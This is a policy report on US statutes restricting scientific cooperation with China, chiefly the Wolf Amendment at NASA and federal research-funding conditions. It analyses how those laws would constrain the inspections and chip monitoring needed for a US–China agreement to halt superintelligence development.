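# US laws that restrict scientific and technology cooperation with China, and what they would mean for an agreement to halt superintelligence

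## What a halt agreement would require and what kinds of US law restrict it

Since 2011, the US Congress has passed a series of laws that limit scientific and technical cooperation with China. Some stop government agencies from spending money on joint work. Others control what American companies, universities and investors may sell to China, buy from it, share with it or fund there. Congress wrote these laws with espionage, technology theft and military rivalry in mind, but they would also apply to an agreement between the two countries to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of mental work.

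In a halt agreement, states stop or pause AI development beyond a set level of capability or computing power. The United States and China trust each other too little to rely on promises, so the agreement would need verification that each side complies, through inspections, monitoring devices and declarations of what each side owns. These checks would bring Chinese officials into contact with American data centres, chips and engineers, and Congress has spent fifteen years restricting much of that contact. The restrictions are statutory bars, meaning that Congress enacted them or an agency imposes them under a statute.

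### What two proposals would have the countries do

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. The treaty has fifteen articles, and MIRI presents it as one example of such an agreement (*Summary*, 2026). In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a broader plan in phases. In the first phase, countries pass domestic laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and in the second they set up international institutions to maintain those controls.

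MIRI's draft limits AI by the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones don't. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only members at first, governs the agreement and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under it.

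For verification, each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a facility declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller, undetected cluster could do little harm. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, using cameras and power meters. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run in the middle band in writing before it began, after checking that the code used only permitted techniques. Chinese officials working in American data centres could therefore block such training runs by American companies, and American officials would have the same power in China.

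The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. As long as the Council has only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory, so verification would depend mostly on the permanent monitoring and each side's own intelligence work. American and Chinese officials would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations and interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics.

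The shared research in MIRI's draft is mainly research on monitoring. The Technical Body would lead the development of better tools for checking what chips are doing, and the parties would have to support it. Current chips lack security features strong enough for remote monitoring against a capable state, and Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier estimate, think good ones would take two to five years to develop. Until then, monitoring has to be done on site. Neither government is likely to trust a device that only the other has examined, so engineers from both would presumably need to study the same designs. The draft leaves little room for wider collaboration on AI because it forbids the parties to share prohibited research, which can include more efficient training methods and faster AI chips. *A Narrow Path* goes further towards joint science by proposing GUARD, an international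 laboratory in which member countries would pool researchers and resources.

The third group of acts is the exchange of information. Each country would file a register of its chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. Each country would also announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead. The Technical Body would pass everything it received to the US and Chinese governments without filtering. The Chinese government would therefore receive any register that Amazon or Microsoft helped to fill in.

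Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk that verification leaks sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. Some clauses in their draft agreement limit leaks. Inspectors may not carry data out of a training facility, and military or intelligence sites may have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. These clauses help protect secrets, but they do not by themselves make a visit or a disclosure lawful under US statutes. The draft requires each party to enact or amend laws where needed to punish forbidden research, but changing conflicting US laws more broadly would take implementing legislation, a statute that gives an international agreement effect at home.

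### How far the official talks have come

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit produced the first standing arrangement on AI between their governments. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use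 their AI dialogue mechanisms well and to prevent misuse of the technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

The Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, that both governments had confirmed the incident channel, but it saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

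Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had focused on the channel in talks before the summit, described a somewhat fuller programme in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

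Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, mentions no inspections, limits on training or agreed exchange of testing methods. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no contradiction between the military understanding and the competition over chips. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters describes the business left for that meeting as tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

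In an appendix to MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues sketch how the two countries could reach the full agreement in stages. First, the two heads of state jointly declare that they rule out certain uses of AI. The countries then set up secure channels between senior officials, make yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems and give advance notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that. The Shenzhen understanding resembles the declaration, and the incident channel resembles the secure channels, but the countries don't yet have anything like the disclosures or advance notice. Talks about incidents and military doctrine need few permissions from Congress, but the later stages would need many more because they involve technical data, equipment and visits.

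### The science agreement of 1979 and its narrower renewal

The two governments also have a much older framework for joint science, the US–China Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, a month after the countries opened diplomatic relations. It sets common terms, for instance on intellectual property, and individual agencies make their own arrangements under it. The original text named agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences and engineering as possible fields. American and Chinese health researchers went on to run a large trial in China in the 1990s, which showed that folic acid taken around the time of conception prevents spina bifida and related birth defects.

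For decades the two sides renewed the agreement about every five years with little controversy. By 2023 members of Congress were urging the State Department to let it expire, arguing that China had used joint research to strengthen its military and its industries. The Biden administration extended it twice, by six months each time, and it lapsed in August 2024 while negotiations continued. On 13 December 2024 the governments signed a protocol renewing it for five years from the August expiry.

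The renewed agreement is narrower. According to the State Department, it covers only basic research between government agencies and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, an official US category that includes AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The protocol also added rules on researcher safety, transparency, equal access to data and dispute resolution. On any ordinary reading, joint work on tamper-proof monitoring of AI chips would fall outside these terms. Two agencies could still lawfully cooperate on such work under a separate arrangement, but they would have to create it from scratch, and it would remain subject to every statutory bar.

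### Six kinds of restriction

US law restricts cooperation with China in six main ways, which differ in whom they bind and how they end. For a halt agreement, how a restriction ends matters as much as what it prohibits. An official can lift some restrictions with a signature, while others need a vote in both houses of Congress.

A spending rider, or appropriations rider, forbids the agencies funded by a yearly spending law to use that money for a stated purpose. The Constitution allows no spending without an appropriation, so an agency cannot just pay for the activity some other way. The rider lapses with the spending law, normally after one fiscal year, unless Congress renews it. Congress has kept the Wolf Amendment, which restricts bilateral cooperation with China by NASA and OSTP, in force this way since 2011.

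Funding conditions apply to universities, laboratories and individual scientists that receive federal research money. To get a grant, the recipient must disclose foreign ties and stay out of certain arrangements, such as Chinese state programmes that recruit scientists abroad. The conditions do not apply to researchers who take no federal money. Each condition lasts as long as the award, and the statute behind it usually stays in force until Congress changes it.

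Export licensing has the widest scope, since it binds any company, university or private person that holds controlled American technology. The holder needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send listed goods, software or technical information to China. In the interview that AsiaOne carried, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. The department can lift the restriction for a given shipment by granting a licence, or generally by rewriting the rule. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An American company might therefore need an export licence to show its equipment to a Chinese inspector. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this problem, though they mention deemed exports as an existing tool for containing dangerous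 AI research.

A procurement ban bars federal agencies, and often their contractors, from buying or using certain products. The best-known example, from 2018, covers telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies. Such a ban generally has no end date. It stops applying if Congress repeals it, or in a given case if an official uses a waiver, which is a power written into the law to set the restriction aside. For a halt agreement, these bans would cause difficulty with the cameras, sensors and sealed computers that both governments are supposed to trust.

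Access rules bind the officials who control entry to American laboratories, bases and other sensitive sites, and the officers who conduct military exchanges. They bar some or all Chinese citizens from a site, or prohibit contacts with the Chinese military from covering certain subjects. Many allow exceptions for a particular person or visit. The rules last until Congress repeals the statute or, if an agency made the rule, until the agency withdraws it.

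Investment prohibitions bar American investors and companies from putting money into Chinese firms that work on listed technologies, including AI. The Treasury Department runs the system and can exempt a transaction. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 (COINS Act) gave these limits their own statute, so the President can no longer remove them by changing policy alone.

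Several of these laws can restrict a single act under a halt agreement. For example, OSTP staff might arrange for Chinese inspectors to install a jointly designed camera at a government laboratory that trains AI models. The staff would have to consider the Wolf Amendment, the laboratory would have to consider its access rules and the procurement bans, and the engineers who explained the hardware to the inspectors would have to consider the export regulations. An exception under one law would not remove the restrictions in the others.

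### How a China provision becomes law

Few of the China restrictions passed Congress as separate bills. A separate bill needs floor time in both chambers and, in the Senate, usually 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Members therefore attach their proposals to bills that Congress has to pass anyway, most often to two annual ones.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defence policy and authorises military programmes. The Armed Services Committee of each chamber drafts its own version, and members add amendments in committee and on the floor, many of them copied from bills that had stalled elsewhere. Senior members of the two committees then negotiate a common text, and may drop or soften provisions or insert ones that neither chamber had debated at length. Both chambers then vote on the whole text. Congress has completed an NDAA every year since 1961, so sponsors value a place in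 it. The COINS Act became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. Provisions in an NDAA stay in force after the fiscal year the act covers unless they contain an expiry date.

The President can sign or veto the whole act but cannot strike out one section. Vetoes are rare, and Congress can override them, as it did on 1 January 2021 after Trump vetoed the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. A President who wanted a halt agreement could face a new China provision in a bill that also authorises military pay.

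Riders are clauses in the annual spending laws. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee has twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts the bill for its own group of agencies. House rules discourage changes to permanent law in a spending bill, but they permit a clause that limits what the money may pay for, so riders tend to begin "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used" and then name the forbidden purpose. A single subcommittee chair can often get such a clause into the draft. The staff who prepare the next year's bill start from the old text, so the clause stays unless somebody makes the effort to remove it and takes the blame for doing so. When Congress misses its deadline and passes a stopgap law, that law normally carries the existing riders forward too. A restriction that formally lasts twelve months can therefore continue after its author leaves Congress, as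 the Wolf Amendment has since Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia left in January 2015.

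## The Wolf Amendment and its record at NASA

Frank Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA when he wrote his amendment in 2011. The previous autumn, NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, had toured China's space facilities on President Obama's behalf to judge whether Chinese astronauts could take part in research on the International Space Station. Wolf had told him not to go, Bolden recalled in *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* (2021), Secure World Foundation's transcript of a discussion. Wolf wanted to punish China for human rights abuses and cyberattacks and to keep it from getting American technology. Scott Pace, executive secretary of the National Space Council from 2017 to 2020, said in the same discussion that Wolf thought it wrong to cooperate with such a government, whatever the benefits.

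### The text, clause by clause

The fiscal year 2026 version of the Wolf Amendment is section 526 of Public Law 119-74, enacted in January 2026. Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) contains the text as it came before the House on 8 January. Subsection (a) forbids NASA and OSTP to use money from the act to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any bilateral policy, programme, order or contract to work with China or a Chinese-owned company. Because the ban covers designing and planning, staff may not spend paid time preparing a joint project, even one that would start only after Congress approved it. The ban applies even if neither side pays the other.

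The 2021 version also named the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy and that Trump revived in 2017. The 2026 version names only NASA and OSTP. In 2011, OSTP kept meeting Chinese officials despite the rider, arguing that the President controls diplomacy.

Subsection (a) makes an exception for activities "specifically authorized by a law enacted after the date of enactment of this Act". Each yearly renewal of the rider is a new act with a new date. If the exception is read literally, a 2027 statute authorising a joint project would no longer satisfy it once the next year's rider took effect, and Congress would have to authorise the project again.

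Subsection (b) forbids using the money to host official Chinese visitors at facilities "belonging to or utilized by" NASA, which includes buildings that NASA uses but does not own. The subsection does not contain the word "bilateral", so involving a third country does not obviously make such a visit lawful.

The section does not define China or a Chinese-owned company, so NASA has had to define both. NASA treats as Chinese-owned any company that the People's Republic owns or that is incorporated under Chinese law, according to *Public Law 112*, guidance from the University of Texas at El Paso. An American manufacturer's subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai would therefore count. Northwestern's *NASA Compliance Updates* adds that China includes Hong Kong and Macau but not Taiwan.

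NASA also applies the amendment to Chinese universities, which matters more in practice because most joint research happens there. The law firm Ropes & Gray objects that the amendment's wording does not directly support this reading, and traces it to a NASA guidebook of February 2021. The reading seems to be older, since the University of California had already told researchers in *Restrictions on Funding Activities with the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (2020) that Chinese universities count as incorporated under Chinese law. The interpretation is NASA's, so the agency could presumably narrow it without Congress changing the text.

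### The certification route and the yearly renewals

Under subsections (c) and (d), NASA or OSTP may go ahead with an otherwise prohibited activity if it consults the FBI and then certifies two things. The activity must pose "no risk" of passing to China any technology, data or other information with implications for national or economic security. It must also involve no knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The agency must send the certification to the FBI and the Appropriations Committees of both chambers at least 30 days before the activity, describing its purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

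Descriptions of this route often differ from the amendment's text. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes it as certification by the FBI, and Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes it as prior approval from Congress. Under the text, the agency certifies, the FBI advises, and the committees receive notice. Congress does not have to vote or reply. An agency would still hesitate to proceed if the committees objected, because they write its budget.

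The first version, section 1340 of Public Law 112-10 from April 2011, had no certification route, so only a new law could permit a joint activity. Congress added certification seven months later in section 539 of Public Law 112-55, the second of the two provisions that UMBC's *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China* lists as the source of the restriction. The agency then had to certify only that no sensitive technology or information would leak, and to give 14 days' notice. The ban itself has hardly changed in fifteen years, but later acts tightened the conditions for an exception by lengthening the notice to 30 days and adding the human rights test and the consultation with the FBI.

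The rider's text for fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, depends on a House spending bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) announced that the committee had approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, and the committee later reported it to the full House. Hal Rogers, who chairs the subcommittee, said the bill would keep America's edge over China and protect its technology, so he is unlikely to want the rider dropped. If Congress passes a stopgap law instead, section 526 would normally continue on its 2026 terms.

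### Where bilateral work ends

NASA decides whether work is bilateral mostly by counting countries. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* explains this to staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech runs for NASA. A NASA-funded scientist may write a paper with Chinese colleagues if at least one co-author belongs to an institution in a third country; additional American universities do not count. Scientists may use NASA money to attend an international conference in China, but they may not discuss a bilateral project with Chinese participants there. JPL employees also may not give a talk at a Chinese university on the same trip.

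The same reasoning applies to data and equipment. Researchers may use Chinese data that anyone can download, or that they get through an international science team's archive, but they may not make a contract with a Chinese organisation, even an oral one, to get it. They may not lend materials to Chinese scientists. They may buy standard commercial goods from a Chinese company, since an ordinary purchase involves no joint work.

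This test does not depend on the subject of the research. A paper on tides by one American and one Chinese author needs a certification, but adding a Swiss co-author removes that requirement. A paper on satellite navigation can be exempted in the same way, although export controls may still apply to it. The test is easy to apply, but it covers harmless work and exempts some that Congress would probably find more worrying.

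The restriction depends on where people work or study, not on their citizenship, so a Chinese student enrolled only at Northwestern may work on a NASA project. Universities differ on how to treat people with two employers. Northwestern bars an American citizen who also holds a post at a Chinese university. Caltech lets a co-investigator with posts at a Chinese and a non-Chinese university take part under the non-Chinese one, but the same guidance excludes a visiting researcher from China who still has a position there.

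### How the exceptions have worked

The best-known dispute was over a conference planned for autumn 2013 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, on findings from Kepler, a space telescope that searched for planets around other stars. NASA officials turned down Chinese applicants because the conference was at a NASA site. Kulacki (2013), in *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation*, recounts that two prominent American scientists then announced a boycott and Wolf sent a sharp letter, after which NASA invited the applicants to reapply. Bolden later said that NASA had overreacted, and that Wolf did not mind vetted Chinese scientists attending as long as NASA spent nothing to bring them. Published accounts of the reversal, which took a few weeks, mention a different reading of the same law but no certification.

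An agreement on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape, rotation and gravity, took much longer to restore. NASA and Chinese scientists had cooperated under it since 1997 and had renewed it in 2010. NASA suspended the work after April 2011 and resumed it in autumn 2013, after Bolden had discussed it with Wolf. Kulacki objected that Wolf was breaking his own law by consenting to bilateral work, but this overstates the case, because by then NASA could have proceeded lawfully by certifying the work. Kulacki also complained that NASA officials could not know what the law allowed without asking Wolf personally, and the Kepler dispute supports this complaint.

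NASA has cleared several exchanges of space data since then. Bolden said NASA briefed Congress before giving China landing-site data for Chang'e-3, China's first lunar lander with a rover, which landed in December 2013. NASA later supplied pictures of the lander and rover on the surface.

When Chang'e-4 landed on the far side of the Moon in January 2019, China told NASA the time and coordinates so that NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter could look for the dust the landing threw up. The orbiter was not in position during the landing, but photographed the site some weeks later. NASA had cleared this exchange with Congress and made its data public. NASA does not routinely publish its certifications, so it is hard to know how long the clearance took.

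The exchange of Mars orbit data had a more practical purpose, which was to check for possible collisions. China's Tianwen-1 entered orbit around Mars in February 2021, joining American, European, Indian and Emirati spacecraft, and NASA needed its trajectory. China's space agency said that working-level talks with NASA ran from January to March, and NASA's acting administrator, Steve Jurczyk, disclosed the exchange that March. NASA described it as part of coordination with all the agencies that had spacecraft at Mars, but it had to deal with China directly to get the data.

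China's Chang'e-5 mission brought 1.7 kilograms of lunar soil and rock to Earth in December 2020. In 2023 China invited foreign scientists to apply for samples. In late November of that year, NASA told American researchers it had certified to Congress that it intended to let those with NASA funding apply. The permission covered only these samples. In April 2025, about 17 months after NASA's notice, China announced loans to seven institutions in six countries, including Brown University and Stony Brook University. China's selection process and the loan terms took up most of that time.

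Certification suits exchanges like these, which were small and easy to describe in advance, and whose data was mostly going to be public anyway. It has not produced the standing joint programme in human spaceflight that Bolden wanted. He said officials drafted an agreement on Chinese visits to the space station for the rest of Obama's presidency, but NASA never went back to Congress for permission.

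Some of the amendment's effect comes from caution that its text does not require. In 2013 the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that arranges exchanges, planned a behind-the-scenes tour of the Johnson Space Center in Houston for young American and Chinese leaders. Jon Lowet, who organised the trip, said at a Secure World Foundation event that NASA withdrew the invitation about a week before the group arrived but told them they could still come as ordinary tourists. A scientist at NASA's Langley centre wrote during the same event that staff there had been told not even to answer emails from Chinese addresses. Pace thought such advice might have more to do with computer security and export rules than with the amendment.

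The main obstacle was sometimes on the Chinese side rather than in the American rules. Bolden said NASA worked for years on an air traffic agreement with China's civil authorities, but when he travelled to China to sign it, there was no signing ceremony. An acquaintance from Boeing told him that a general in the Chinese air force had to agree. Once NASA brought the air force into the talks, the agreement went through quickly. Pace recalled that Chinese counterparts agreed to warn NASA before a Chang'e spacecraft hit the Moon, so that the American orbiter could observe the plume, but then gave no warning. Even when the American rules permit an exchange, the Chinese officials who promised it evidently may not be able to deliver it.

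### The House investigation of 2026

On 14 May 2026 the Select Committee published an investigation into whether NASA had been enforcing the rider. Its staff used Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, to search ten years of papers for those that acknowledged NASA and whose authors all worked in the United States or China. They found more than 2,000. They read the acknowledgements by hand, kept the papers that cited a NASA grant number or said NASA had funded the work, and dropped those that had only used NASA data. They also left out papers with very long author lists. Hundreds remained, and the committee called them potential violations. NASA told the committee that since the rider began it had issued fewer than 50 certifications, which covered conferences, meetings and some work in science and aeronautics.

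The papers range widely in sensitivity. One from 2025 is about calculating tides. Another 2025 paper, on robot swarms, has authors at Marshall University and Peking University. A third from 2025, on decision-making algorithms, acknowledges a NASA grant for autonomous cargo aircraft and funding from the US Navy and Army. One of its authors works at Beihang University, which has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2001. Foreign organisations on that list cannot receive controlled items without a licence. A 2026 paper on satellite images has one author at NASA headquarters and another at the University of Hong Kong.

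The committee's best-documented case is a NASA award to Arizona State University, with Stanford University as a partner. Arizona State had repeatedly certified that the project involved no Chinese collaboration. A Stanford researcher on the project then listed a 2024 paper with Chinese co-authors as a result of the award. The researcher also had not told NASA about holding a position at a Beijing institute that belongs to China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. NASA reviewed the award after a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and Senator Charles Grassley, and found that several certifications appeared to be false. The committee also cites a December 2024 civil settlement with the University of Delaware, which had failed to disclose a professor's ties to the Chinese state on a NASA grant.

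Ropes & Gray find two gaps in the method. A researcher may do all the work in the United States, take a job in China before publication and list both affiliations on the paper, so the work would wrongly appear to be a bilateral project. Or NASA may pay for half of a scientist's time while another funder pays for the scientist's unrelated project with Chinese colleagues. The search cannot distinguish these cases from real violations because it checks only the published paper, not where people worked or who paid for each part. The committee does not claim that every paper broke the law, but it argues that a NASA acknowledgement on a paper with Chinese co-authors creates a "strong presumption" that the grant covered the work.

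The firm and the committee also disagree about what a shared byline proves. The committee argues that authors by definition contribute intellectually, and that the valuable exchange happens before publication, when colleagues share methods, early results and know-how that are never published. This fairly describes most joint research, so open publication does not prove that nothing of value was shared. But the committee calls NASA's guidance on joint papers clear while listing several cases that the guidance does not settle. One involves a British university's campus in China. Another is a paper by Texan and Chinese authors that used public data from Japan's space agency, which may or may not make it multilateral.

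The gap between hundreds of papers and fewer than 50 certifications is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the papers are only suspected cases and many researchers may never have told NASA about their Chinese co-authors, in which case NASA had nothing to certify. The gap does show that NASA was not checking. The committee found that programme managers did not systematically review the publications that grant holders reported to them, though many of the Chinese affiliations were printed on the first page. NASA has since set up a research security office and begun to revise its award terms. The committee praised these steps and also wants NASA to suspend universities that repeatedly break the rules. Separate disclosure rules apply to university research that other agencies fund.

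### Whether the rider protected technology or slowed China

China's record makes it hard to argue that the rider slowed its space programme. Since 2011 China has landed on the far side of the Moon, put a rover on Mars, built a permanent space station and brought samples back from both sides of the Moon. Bolden said in 2021 that China was keeping to a plan it had laid out by 2010.

Some critics go further and argue that exclusion made China a stronger rival. Makena Young of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Secure World Foundation that China built its own station because it had no way to contribute to the international one. The rider does not explain this well, because China launched its first test station in 2011 and Bolden had already been inside the module on his visit the year before. Kevin Pollpeter of the research organisation CNA pointed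 out that China had approved its human spaceflight programme in 1992 to compete with the United States, and said it would probably do what it wanted in space with or without American cooperation. If he is right, the rider neither slowed the programme much nor caused its success.

The rider's effect on technology protection is harder to judge, because nobody can count any transfers it prevented. In a debate that Payload covered, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute defended the rider, arguing that the Chinese military is closely involved in the country's space programme, including its university research. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replied that rules such as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control exports of military technology, already protect it more effectively. Bolden likewise said that NASA had safeguards in place before 2011.

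Hart's argument overlooks the rider's ability to stop the informal exchange of know-how that worries the committee. Export controls mostly exempt basic research intended for open publication, whereas the rider applies to any bilateral project. But if hundreds of such projects went ahead anyway, as the committee believes, the rider has protected much less than its supporters hoped. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) concludes that the government should enforce the rider strictly. The same evidence also suggests that a ban does little when the agency relies on universities to report on themselves.

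People also disagree about how much cooperation the rider has prevented. Pace doubted that it was holding up "some large backlog of wonderful projects", and thought anything worth doing with China could pass its tests. Marco Aliberti of the European Space Policy Institute said that the rider had succeeded only in preventing substantive cooperation, and had pushed China towards other partners over whom Washington had less control. Bolden complained in 2013 that the law put NASA "in a pretty tight box", but said in 2021 that it had limited little except human spaceflight.

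Pace argues that cooperation in space follows better political relations and rarely creates them, which seems to fit the history. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on détente in 1972 and flew their joint mission three years later. On that view, the rider has done little harm while relations were bad. It would do more harm if the two governments wanted to work together but their space agencies had no recent practice in doing so. Payload reported no sign that Congress was considering repeal, and the leaders of the space committees in both chambers have supported the rider.

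### What a copy for AI agencies would do

The Wolf Amendment does not cover the Treasury, State or Commerce Departments, or private AI companies except for work they do with NASA's money. Treasury officials can therefore discuss AI incidents with their Chinese counterparts without certifying anything under section 526, but OSTP cannot use its appropriation for a bilateral AI programme unless it certifies the activity. Commerce has only a reporting duty under section 532 of the same act, which requires it, NASA and the National Science Foundation to tell the Appropriations Committees every quarter about official travel to China.

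Congress could easily extend the ban to Commerce. The same part of the spending law funds Commerce and NASA, so drafters could add the department's name to section 526. The ban would then cover the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that evaluates advanced AI models. Other acts fund State and Treasury, and those would need their own riders. The White House budget office has proposed a broader rule on research funding, which would in effect extend the Wolf restriction to all federal agencies and to federally funded scientists, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The rule was due to take effect in December 2026. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) quotes critics who fear a "near-complete decoupling" of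 the two countries' science.

If Congress copied the Wolf Amendment word for word to cover the agency verifying a two-country halt agreement, the rider would block most of the government's own part in verification. The agency's engineers could not design a chip monitor with Chinese engineers, or even plan to. The agency could not host Chinese inspectors at its own sites, and the phrase "utilized by" might extend this ban to a private data centre where it rents computers. In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the two countries at first run the agreement alone, so an official who arranged an inspection between them would clearly be doing bilateral work.

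Certification would help only with small steps. An agency could probably certify a meeting about how to name and report AI incidents, much as NASA cleared the exchange of Mars orbit data. It could not honestly certify that a register of America's AI chips, with their locations, posed no risk of giving China information that matters for national security, because the register's purpose is to give China that information. The agency would also have to describe each visit to Congress 30 days ahead, which rules out the draft's 24-hour challenge inspections.

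A rider copied from the Wolf Amendment would still allow some cooperation. If an international organisation with several member countries ran the inspections, American agencies could take part under NASA's present reading of "bilaterally", although the ban on hosting official visitors might still keep Chinese inspectors out of government buildings. The Select Committee would probably resist an arrangement that included a third country only to make it count as multilateral, since it wants NASA to judge partnerships by their substance. Officials could publish safety research for Chinese scientists to read, and use whatever China published. The rider would not stop an AI company that took no money from the agency from letting Chinese inspectors into its data centre, but the company would need to check the export rules before showing them the hardware.

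## Conditions on federal research money

The Wolf Amendment binds university scientists only in work that NASA funds. For most other research with China, Congress and the agencies restrict cooperation by deciding who may receive a grant and on what terms. A university that breaks these terms can lose the grant, and few American laboratories could operate without federal funds. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, sets the strictest terms. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities, plans to adopt similar terms.

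### How a list became a limit on funding

Section 1286 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, enacted in 2018, ordered the Pentagon to work with universities to protect defence research from theft and foreign influence. Later amendments also require it to list foreign institutions that it judges a risk to that research, and foreign programmes for recruiting scientists. The Pentagon published its first lists in June 2023. At first, the Section 1286 list served mainly as a warning. Reviewers looked harder at applicants with ties to a listed institution, but the section did not bar the Pentagon from funding joint projects with one.

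Section 238 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 gave the list legal force. It barred the Pentagon from awarding a university a grant or contract "for the specific purposes" of conducting fundamental research with a listed institution, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024). Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Section 226 of the same act requires the Pentagon's branches to check periodically whether their university awards comply with the department's security policy.

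The limit originally covered one year's money. Section 215 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 extended it for another year and kept the waiver, as *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reported when the final text came out. Negotiators dropped the broader SAFE Research Act from the same bill. The Pentagon can usually commit research money for two years, so the limit applies to leftover 2026 money until September 2027. It will apply to fiscal 2027 money only if Congress extends it again.

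Published summaries of section 215 disagree about what triggers it. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* says it restricts funding if an individual receives support from a listed entity. In the decision matrix that Department of War staff use to review proposals, the limit instead depends on the purpose of the award, and "collaboration" means research that the proposal itself plans to conduct with a listed entity or its employees (Department of War, 2026). On that reading, a professor who has a separate project with a listed university can still receive a Pentagon grant for other work. The limit also applies only to awards to institutions of higher education, so section 215 would not stop the Pentagon from hiring a company to do the same joint research.

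The Assistant Secretary for Science and Technology, currently Joseph Jewell, can waive the limit for an individual grant or contract after determining that the waiver serves US national security. This test is more flexible than the Wolf Amendment's "no risk" standard. Jewell could approve a joint project on monitoring AI chips even if Chinese engineers would learn something from it, on the grounds that the United States needs a monitor that both sides trust. But each waiver covers only one award, and Jewell also helps run the Pentagon's campaign to end such partnerships.

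### The rules on talent programmes

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 restricts researchers' participation in foreign talent recruitment programmes. Its rules apply across all federal research agencies and do not need to be renewed each year. Through these programmes, a government pays scientists abroad to take a post, set up a laboratory or bring in other researchers. China's Thousand Talents Plan is the best known. The act bars an agency from funding a project if any of the project's key researchers takes part in a "malign" programme.

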